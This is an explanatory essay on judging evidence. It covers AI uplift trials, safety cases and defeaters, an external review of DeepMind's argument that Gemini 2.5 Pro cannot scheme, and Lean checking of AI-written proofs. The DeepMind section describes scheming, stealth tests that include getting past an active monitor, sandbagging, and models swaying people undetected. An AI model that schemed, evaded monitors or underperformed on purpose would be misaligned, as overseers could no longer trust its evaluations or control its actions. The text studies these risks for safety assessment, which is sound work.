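The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because so few people finished that a rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from nine percentage points worse with language models to six points better. A six-point improvement would nearly double the internet group's success rate. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and on growing cells, 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. In an analysis they had not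 planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

People may cite whichever figures fit what they already believe, the 1.4 if they think AI is dangerous and the 5.2% and 6.6% if they don't. The planned result deserves more weight than the later analysis. But "no significant difference" in a trial this small doesn't justify telling a regulator that the help is zero.

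The models in the trial were also more than a year old by the time of METR's November 2026 report. Citing the trial to show that current models are harmless assumes that newer models help novices no more than those did, which Hong and colleagues did not test. The claim that newer models must now be dangerous because they score higher on written tests relies on the same kind of evidence that overstated the effect in 2025.

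## Safety cases: structured arguments that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A regulator who hears that a new AI model is harmless can ask the company for one. Technical standards and regulations already require safety cases for cars, railway signalling, nuclear plants, defence equipment, and oil and gas installations, and AI developers have become interested in them.

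### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this control system fails dangerously less than once per million hours", which its author splits into sub-claims that should together establish it. The author keeps splitting until each remaining claim can be supported directly by one piece of evidence, such as a test log. The result is a tree, often drawn as a diagram of boxes and arrows.

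*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) works through one branch of a safety case, the claim that a company tested its software properly. It has three sub-claims: the method for judging whether each test passed was sound, the testers followed a sound procedure, and the software they tested is the software the company will install. Even if all three are true, the testing could mislead if something else went wrong. The argument therefore also needs a claim, supported by its own evidence, that nothing else could make the testing misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a side claim. It is one kind of warrant, a statement that justifies moving from the sub-claims to the claim above them.

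The engineers would probably leave such a statement out of the forty-page report, because writers seldom declare that they have thought of everything. In a safety case, the reviewer can point to the side claim and ask how the company searched for other threats. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that the claim must be true if its sub-claims are. Authors who can't yet achieve this should add a placeholder side claim that something is missing, with no evidence under it, to keep the gap visible.

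A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). At four and a half minutes a page, the pace of the reviewer with the forty-page report, reading it once would take more than 37 hours, not counting the supporting documents. Yu and colleagues warn that reviewers who first have to find the argument in the paperwork may end up checking its presentation instead of its content.

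### The Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

The British government appointed a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, three years after the crash. The safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his findings that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. He concluded that if the people who prepared it had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risks and the crash would not have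 happened.

He thought a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, had fatally undermined the work. A 30-year record is some evidence of safety, but it is much better evidence against frequent fires than against rare ones, which a safety case is also supposed to find. If a hidden fault would destroy one aircraft every 30 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no such loss in 30 years, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7 in favour of there being no such fault.

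Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* describes Haddon-Cave's criticism of a military culture in which safety existed mainly on paper. He proposed keeping safety cases but making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on paperwork. They would then also be easier to check.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the safety case format itself because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The aid officials showed the same confirmation bias when they judged data. Leveson recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

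Defenders of safety cases accept much of this. Bloomfield and Rushby call confirmation bias a natural concern, since a safety case's authors are arguing in the system's favour. They think competent outside review is a good defence, but it usually comes late and only occasionally, so authors also need to look for flaws as they write. They also warn that excessive caution leads authors to collect unnecessary evidence and can even lead to the rejection of good systems.

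The Nimrod inquiry supports both critics and defenders of safety cases. The people who wrote the aircraft's safety case assumed it was safe, as Leveson would expect, and having an independent adviser did not prevent the failure. But Haddon-Cave blamed poor work and thought a competent safety case would have found the danger. An inquiry into one crash can't show how often writing a safety case has led engineers to find a fault in time.

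### Writing down the doubts

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to build Leveson's suspicion into the safety case. The people writing the case search for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would invalidate a step of the argument if they were true. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence doesn't support the claim, for example that the outside laboratory tested an earlier version of the control system. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a dangerous failure in service.

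For each defeater, the authors must show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. They record each response in the safety case. They can stop when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, a standard that Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasibility.

Authors must also ask how likely their evidence would be if the claim were false, which is the question behind the likelihood ratio. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe is

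(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where e is the evidence and c is the claim. It is zero when the likelihood ratio is 1, one half when the ratio is 3, and close to 1 when the ratio is very large. In one of their examples, a company says its method of judging test results is sound because it worked on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed slightly since then. The old record would look the same whether or not the method can handle the new requirements, so without further information the measure is zero.

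In another example, the evidence is that the system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass a thousand tests if nobody counts the failures, just as an advocate who writes enough drafts will eventually produce a convincing one. Bloomfield and Rushby replace this with the stricter claim that the system passed N tests in a row and that nobody observed any failures outside that run.

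They also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A team that works entirely alone may attack points that the original argument does not depend on, so some contact between the two teams helps.

Finding defeaters depends on the imagination of whoever is looking. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published defeaters into seven categories that reviewers can use as a checklist. In one of their examples, an uncalibrated battery monitor undermines the claim that a small drone has enough charge for a flight. Few safety cases are public, so they had only six safety arguments to work from, some of them their own. A checklist made from known defeaters also may not help with a new kind of system.

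Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases and similar documents. Twelve had used defeaters. One of them said that his or her organisation had written several safety cases for earlier releases of a product, then looked for doubts and found about 25 problems it had never noticed, about a dozen of which were hard to fix. This suggests that the earlier safety cases had serious gaps, but it is one person's recollection, and a careful review by another method might have found many of the same problems.

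The interviewees also said they didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters, and some feared that leaving resolved ones in the document would invite undue criticism. An author can reword an ordinary claim as a defeater and then resolve it, which makes the argument look more thoroughly challenged than it was. Experts disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to its earlier level. In terms of likelihood ratios, the answer depends on how likely the search was to find a fatal flaw if there was one, so resolving ten trivial defeaters provides almost no evidence of safety.

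### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument, which has two branches:

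- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its setting, can use them, and looks for more.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If both branches of the argument are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind did not have to show that the model had good goals, which would be harder. A reader can also accept every test result but reject the conclusion if severe harm turns out not to require both abilities.

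### From a first reading to counter-cases

Six people reviewed the safety case, each spending about one day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

The reviewers first studied the Assurance 2.0 method. Each then read the safety case alone and listed doubts, without following a set procedure. Next, the group examined what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind wrote in its diagram that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the abstract it wrote "almost certainly incapable", and in the text it discussed only harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal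 deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

Next, two of the reviewers each took one branch of the argument, checked whether every step followed, and criticised the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised, including that AI agents might act too fast for human overseers. The reviewers complained that, for its own defeaters, DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

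The reviewers then modelled the system as a company might use it, with eleven components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve its actions. DeepMind's tests mainly covered the language model, but the other components could supply abilities it lacks. For example, a language model that couldn't work out where it was running might find out from instructions or files that an employee gives it.

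Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, arguing that DeepMind's tests could not show that the abilities were absent, that DeepMind had assumed human oversight would work, and that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it.

The reviewers credit the structured method with revealing the important concerns, but their own account gives some reason to doubt how much it added. Their combined doubts from the first reading already included many of the points they later developed, and reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering had spotted more of these points immediately. The structured stage also left some early doubts undeveloped, such as the objection that DeepMind had considered whether the model could scheme but not how likely it was to try.

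The structured stage tied each doubt to a particular step, so DeepMind could answer it. But the review had no comparison group working without the method, and all six had studied the method before their first reading. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, also helped design the review, so it is not an independent test of his method.

### Whether severe harm requires great stealth

The reviewers' most important objection was to the premise that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. In its diagram, this became the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short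 paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

They offered two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change passed through the company's normal controls without anyone having to hide it. A misaligned model with similar access might therefore only need to get one harmful change approved.

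CrowdStrike's update refutes the literal claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were also accidents. Companies approve vast numbers of changes and very few go this badly wrong, so a saboteur would have to know which change would cause a disaster and get it past colleagues who might notice. The reviewers also mention the bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately hid unauthorised positions and lost the bank billions. This case is closer to scheming, although people could disagree about how skilled at concealment he had to be.

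The comparison with human employees has other weaknesses, several of which DeepMind had acknowledged. AI systems may produce more work than people can review, and companies may oversee them less closely to save money. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers suggested lowering the stealth threshold or making a stronger case for the oversight. DeepMind could also have limited the claim to a specific setting with specific controls, and withdrawn it wherever those controls were missing.

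### What the tests supported

The reviewers asked whether each set of test results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged the evidence moderate for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show the behaviours that DeepMind tested, and weak for the broad claim that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

One reason was that the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tests by using its tools badly, even if it understood its situation. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support, one requiring the model to cover its tracks and the other requiring it to get past an active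 monitor.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers list the lack of proof against sandbagging among the main gaps in the safety case. Their concern is reasonable, since a capable schemer would have a motive to fail. But behavioural tests alone can never provide such proof, so a reviewer who insisted on it would reject every safety case of this kind, including those for safe models. The reviewers had set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends. That attitude should lower the false acceptance rate but probably raises the false rejection rate.

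The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's argument did not justify a high-stakes decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, though they did not argue that the model would cause severe harm. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the argument to make that decision or published it as research. The safety case looks much better as research. The reviewers praised its clear structure, its thoughtful tests and DeepMind's decision to make them public. They also found it more open about its weaknesses than most public safety justifications for leading AI models, and said its gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

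DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. The review appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the safety case. That was too late to help anyone deciding whether to use the model, but the review could still help people writing the next safety case. The reviewers point out that developers are working to give models some of the abilities that would invalidate such a safety case, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful.

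### How much access reviewers need

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from public documents, so they spent time reconstructing things DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how the model could cause harm. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early, on grounds they found almost immediately, and asked for the missing documents.

The DeepMind reviewers name METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk as the closest work to theirs. METR published one in October 2025 and another, about the model Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. The DeepMind reviewers say their work differed because they had limited contact with the developer.

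Giving reviewers more access to confidential evidence makes their conclusions harder for others to check. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of METR's assessment of the company's research speed had to rely largely on METR's judgement. By contrast, anyone can compare the objections to DeepMind's safety case with the published text. The reviewers of that safety case suggest a compromise, in which a company says that confidential evidence exists, explains its role in the argument, and shows it to trusted outsiders.

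### Putting a number on confidence

Decision-makers reading a safety case will want to know how likely its top claim is to be true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this for a small part of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and the claim depended on all of them.

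Assurance 2.0 has two methods for estimating confidence in a claim from confidence in its components. The first multiplies the components' probabilities, which assumes that they are independent. The second adds up the doubts (100% minus the confidence in each component) and gives a cautious lower limit without assuming independence. For 95% confidence in a claim with seven components, the product method requires 0.95 to the power of one seventh, or about 99.3%, for each component. The sum method allows 5% doubt in total, or about 0.7% per component, which is almost the same. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

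Barrett and colleagues doubt that people can justify such high confidence figures, particularly for judgements about future events. If an argument has several independent lines of support for the same claim, it could require less confidence in each. An author can also make a weaker claim with more confidence, for instance that the chance of severe harm is below a stated figure rather than zero.

Test results alone can rarely justify very high confidence. Suppose the company in the forty-page report wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its system has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the company needs about three million hours of testing without a failure, which would take one machine more than 340 years, or a hundred machines about three and a half years. The DeepMind reviewers note that safety engineers typically demand failure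 probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and that no known method can demonstrate this just by observing how a system behaves.

Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of a panel of human experts to estimate the probabilities. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if they all come from copies of one model.

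Many practitioners distrust these numbers. Of the 19 people Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods and only two had used one on a real system. Some worried that managers would trust a figure that had no sound basis. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposed methods and found that each could give implausible results after small changes to its inventors' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer labels such as low, medium and high, but they suggest that a claim resting on 15 to 25 components, each with high confidence, might deserve only medium confidence.

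Trying to produce a number can still be useful, though the final figure is less trustworthy than what the author learns while calculating it. Barrett and colleagues found that the process improved the safety case, and an author who tries several values can see which component matters most.

### Evidence that structure helps reviewers

It is uncertain whether reviewers judge a structured argument more accurately than the same argument in ordinary prose. Diemert and colleagues write that there are relatively few empirical studies of safety cases, partly because companies keep them confidential. Apart from their own, they list five studies, which interviewed or surveyed 133 practitioners in total. Such studies can show that engineers find structured arguments useful for communication or worry about the extra work, but not whether structured arguments help them catch more mistakes.

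In Diemert and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but people who spend years on an activity may overrate it. All 19 relied on some form of review by colleagues or independent experts. Only six described using the results to help decide whether to deploy a system.

Yu and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers of safety cases and similar documents. They measured whether the models' comments were coherent, useful and informative. They concluded that people still had to refine the reviews, partly because the models sometimes made things up or gave generic advice. Their measures don't show what share of the flaws the models found.

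A planted-error study could settle whether a tree of claims helps reviewers find flaws. Researchers could write the forty-page report both as prose and as a tree, and plant the same flaws in each. They would also need sound versions of both, to check whether the tree only makes reviewers harsher. The result is hard to predict. A tree should make a missing step easier to see, but a diagram with evidence under every box might also impress reviewers by seeming to cover everything. Reviewers at the machine-learning conference gave padded reviews higher marks for that reason.

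## Checks on the claim: proof checkers, replication and tests fixed in advance

A reviewer who reads a safety case is still judging an argument, however clearly it is written. Other checks test the claim itself, so their results don't depend on how well the argument is written. The strictest are in mathematics, where AI systems began producing research-level proofs in large numbers during 2026.

### Proofs that look right

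About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier statements by a fixed rule. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper written strictly this way. Papers give enough detail to convince other specialists, who fill in the rest as they read.

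Specialists sometimes accept a step that doesn't work. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, newspapers around the world announced it, but a reviewer then found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. Fields medallist Terence Tao told Live Science that AI makes such flaws harder to catch. He said bad mathematicians used to write badly and emphasise the wrong things, which warned readers, whereas AI-written proofs, right or wrong, "will always look convincing". If so, looking convincing is almost no evidence that an AI-written proof is correct (a likelihood ratio close to 1), but this is one mathematician's impression, not a measurement.

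In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions for an exercise called First Proof. They had already answered the questions in unpublished work, and they kept their answers encrypted for about a week while AI systems tried, so that nobody could look them up. Experts still had to read the AI-written proofs, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through faulty steps. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second question was probably right, but decided it was wrong after seeing the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. That left at least five answers that OpenAI considered very likely correct. A Google DeepMind team counted six correct answers from its own system, based on the majority view of experts, who disagreed about one of the six.

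Experts can check a proof better by rewriting it than by rereading it, because they have to produce every step. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, then published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. But nine specialists can't do this for hundreds of papers.

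The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), signed by mathematicians, responds to this flood of results. According to The Next Web, it expresses concern that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before other mathematicians have had time to evaluate them.

### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author writes the theorem as a precise statement and then writes the proof as code. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof. The kernel ignores any explanation the author adds, so good writing can't get a bad proof accepted.

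An author can leave a hole in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list both, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check that it contains neither. Lean's kernel could also have a bug. In its plans for the coming year, Lean FRO, which develops Lean, says it wants external checking to become routine for every user, not only experts.

For large projects, mathematicians first draw up a blueprint, a map of all the statements in the proof and how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes software engineers who volunteered on a prime number theorem project, proving one of these statements when they had a few free hours at the weekend. They didn't need to understand the whole theorem, because Lean checked their work.

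Formalisation, the translation of mathematics into such a language, used to be very slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 hours for one page of an undergraduate textbook. He guesses that a research paper takes 20 times as long per page. At that rate, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, would have taken 132,800 hours to formalise, or about 65 years of full-time work. Without the factor of 20, it would still have taken more than three years. OpenAI formalised it in 17 hours.

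AI's ability to write such papers has also changed quickly. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, told Fortune (2026) in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to cover gaps with plausible filler. OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes proof seven weeks later.

In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If 3,000 of those attempts failed, and one in fifty of the failures produced a false proof that specialists could not detect by reading, the release would include 60 such proofs. Lean would reject all 60 if OpenAI had stated the theorems correctly in Lean.

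OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts soon afterwards, all from the group without Lean proofs. We would expect this if Lean filters out mistakes, but the evidence is weak because three is a small number and mathematicians looking for errors had good reason to start with manuscripts that no computer had checked. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematics and physics, noted in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs were wrong, and doubted whether people could trust all the Lean proofs.

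A mathematician who wants to find errors may not need to check a whole paper. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) asked AI systems to check a few dozen published papers. They flagged mistakes in five and were right about all five. If an AI claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Automatic reviewers did much worse in Dycke and Gurevych's test, but those were 2025 systems writing general reviews, which rarely point to something a reader can check so quickly. Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes his AI systems missed, so the absence of a flag is little evidence that a paper is correct.

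### Whether the formal statement is the claim

The proof checker Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what its author announced. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when formalising it, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and Lean would accept a one-line refutation. A careless author could then announce a computer-verified disproof of Fermat's last theorem.

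Real statements are harder to read because they rest on long chains of definitions, and a slip in any definition changes the theorem. The best protection is for other people to write the formal statement before anyone has a proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Because nobody had a proof, they could not have worded the statement to suit one.

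Computer proof checking matters when a proof is too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without sleep would take more than six months. According to Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof the next day. They could do so because a computer had checked the proof, which left people to check the final theorem's statement and assumptions.

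### The Connes dispute

One of OpenAI's earlier results led to a dispute about what a Lean proof establishes. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group, mathematicians can build a larger object called its von Neumann algebra, which may lose information about the group. In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that two different groups of a certain very rigid kind can never have the same algebra.

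On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample as one of ten results. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

The idea resembles adding binary numbers with and without carrying. Without carrying, any number added to itself gives zero. With carrying, 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. The two kinds of addition give different groups. OpenAI used this difference to build much larger groups that differ from each other but have the same von Neumann algebra.

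In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted the abstract of a paper by Nielsen (not the Nielsen who studied status bias in peer review). Nielsen claims to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and found two independent reasons why it fails. Nielsen concludes that the conjecture remains open, and reports having formalised both objections in Lean with no errors and no "sorry".

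Both sides therefore claim to have code that Lean accepts, so neither can settle the matter by pointing out that its code compiles. If OpenAI's theorem and Nielsen's objections formally contradicted each other, Lean's logic would have to be broken. Much more likely, at least one of the formal statements doesn't mean what its author says. A mathematician could find out which by comparing the two statements and their definitions with the conjecture, which is far less work than reading 37,000 lines of proof.

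The refutation of the conjecture no longer depends on OpenAI's construction. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a different pair of groups, found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol under Zhou's guidance. Zhou had a draft proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's groups differ in their abelian part (the part whose elements can be combined in any order), while Zhou keeps that part the same in both groups and changes how the rest of the group acts on it. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, which Anthropic hosts, gives a third counterexample, using groups built from matrices of whole numbers.

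Even if Nielsen were right about OpenAI's groups, the conjecture would still be false unless the other two arguments also failed. The three are not fully independent. AI systems helped with at least two of them, and Zhou notes that the OpenAI construction relies on the same general principle as Zhou's own. A mistake in that principle would invalidate both arguments, although it uses standard mathematics. Zhou checked only selected parts in Lean. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, lists a formalisation of Zhou's counterexample that takes some of the ingredients as assumptions. The reference site MathWorld already treats the conjecture as disproved in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, which seems the best reading of the evidence.

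### Whether the formal proof is the written one

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with instructions to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A reader who learned only that Lean had accepted the result might think the written proof was correct.

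The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives (its rates of change) up to some order, using derivatives of another function up to four orders higher. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it needs derivatives up to five orders higher. Both proofs sum an infinite series, but the terms shrink like the inverse third power of a frequency in the paper and the inverse fourth power in Lean, which accounts for the extra order. The Lean code also uses a different argument to bound the pressure and reaches a different formula.

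Scientific American had reported that certification in Lean all but guarantees the proof's correctness. This is true of the theorem, but certification doesn't guarantee that the 166-page paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The weaker lemma was evidently enough for the Lean proof, so the error, if there is one, doesn't threaten the final theorem. It could cause trouble for anyone who uses the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

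They also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because removing the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. A careful person or a program can still translate a particular paper correctly.

Authors can make it easier to compare a paper with its formal proof. *Unit* (2026) proposes writing formal proofs so that each lemma or step in the text matches one named piece of code, although a reader would still have to judge whether the two agree. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table giving the exact form of each statement its Lean code proves. The main theorem appears there as the paper states it. The paper also notes that one lemma is left out because the formal proof doesn't need it, and that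 one condition in the code requires at least 7 where the paper requires 5.

### What a certificate leaves out

Lean can't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. OpenAI first announced that its ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reports that two of the proofs used ideas from recent papers that OpenAI had not properly cited. The proof about packing balls in high dimensions depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator. OpenAI later reworded its announcement. Even if both proofs are correct, readers who believed the first announcement would have overestimated the achievement.

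Outsiders also learn little from a machine-checked proof if they can't see what it proves. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. It finished a Lean formalisation on 16 October but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Woit pointed out in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that the announcement didn't make clear what "existence" meant. Until OpenAI publishes at least the formal statement, outsiders can't know what the Lean proof establishes.

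### Repeating a calculation or a study

Proof checkers cannot verify claims about the world. The nearest equivalent for a calculation is a code audit, in which someone reruns the original code on the original data and reads the code for mistakes. In 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin did this for an influential economics paper on government debt, which reported that economies shrank by 0.1% a year on average when public debt was above 90% of national income. After corrections, they found average growth of 2.2%. A spreadsheet formula had left out five countries, but most of the difference came from missing data and an unusual way of weighting countries.

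To audit the forty-page report, a specialist would recompute the failure rate from the test logs, which might take a day if the company hands over the logs and the code. An audit can reveal a wrong formula or a missing set of tests, but not whether the sensors recorded the tests properly, because it relies on the same records. Auditors can also overlook things, as one careful reader of the AI 2027 timeline code did.

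In an independent replication, another team collects new data, which can expose faulty measurements and lucky results as well as errors in the analysis. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. Some of the findings that did not replicate may still be right, because a replication can miss a real effect by chance or because it differs from the original in some way that matters.

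Replication often costs as much as the original study, and many journals give authors little credit for it. For some claims it is impossible. Like the company, another team would need centuries of machine time to confirm the control system's claimed failure rate.

### Negative controls

A negative control is usually much cheaper. It shows how often a method gives a convincing result when there is nothing to find. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran an analysis that many researchers used at the time. The analysis showed apparent brain activity, which disappeared when they corrected for the thousands of separate tests involved.

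Suppose the company in the invented case also sells software that reads a part's sensor log and warns if the part is going to fail. The company ran it on the logs of 20 parts that later failed, and it gave a warning for 18. The report describes this as 90% detection, which sounds impressive. The reviewer asks the company to run the same software, with the same settings, on 20 parts that never failed. If 5% of all parts fail, the results could mean very different things:

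| Warnings for the 20 parts that never failed | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Chance that a part with a warning will fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 49% |
| 9 | 2 | 10% |
| 17 | 1.06 | 5% |

In the last row, the software gives a warning for almost everything, so the 90% in the report means nothing. The company could find this out in an afternoon. Even a good result on twenty controls would leave some doubt. If none of them produced a warning, the true rate of false warnings could still be about 14%, which would make the likelihood ratio only 6.5.

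The controls have to resemble the real cases in every respect except the effect. If the failed parts were older and had longer logs, the software might be responding to log length, and a control group of new parts would make it look better than it is. Sometimes it's also hard to be sure that the effect is absent, because a part that hasn't failed yet may fail next week. Even when the method finds nothing in the controls, this doesn't prove the claim, but only rules out one way the method could have produced the result by itself.

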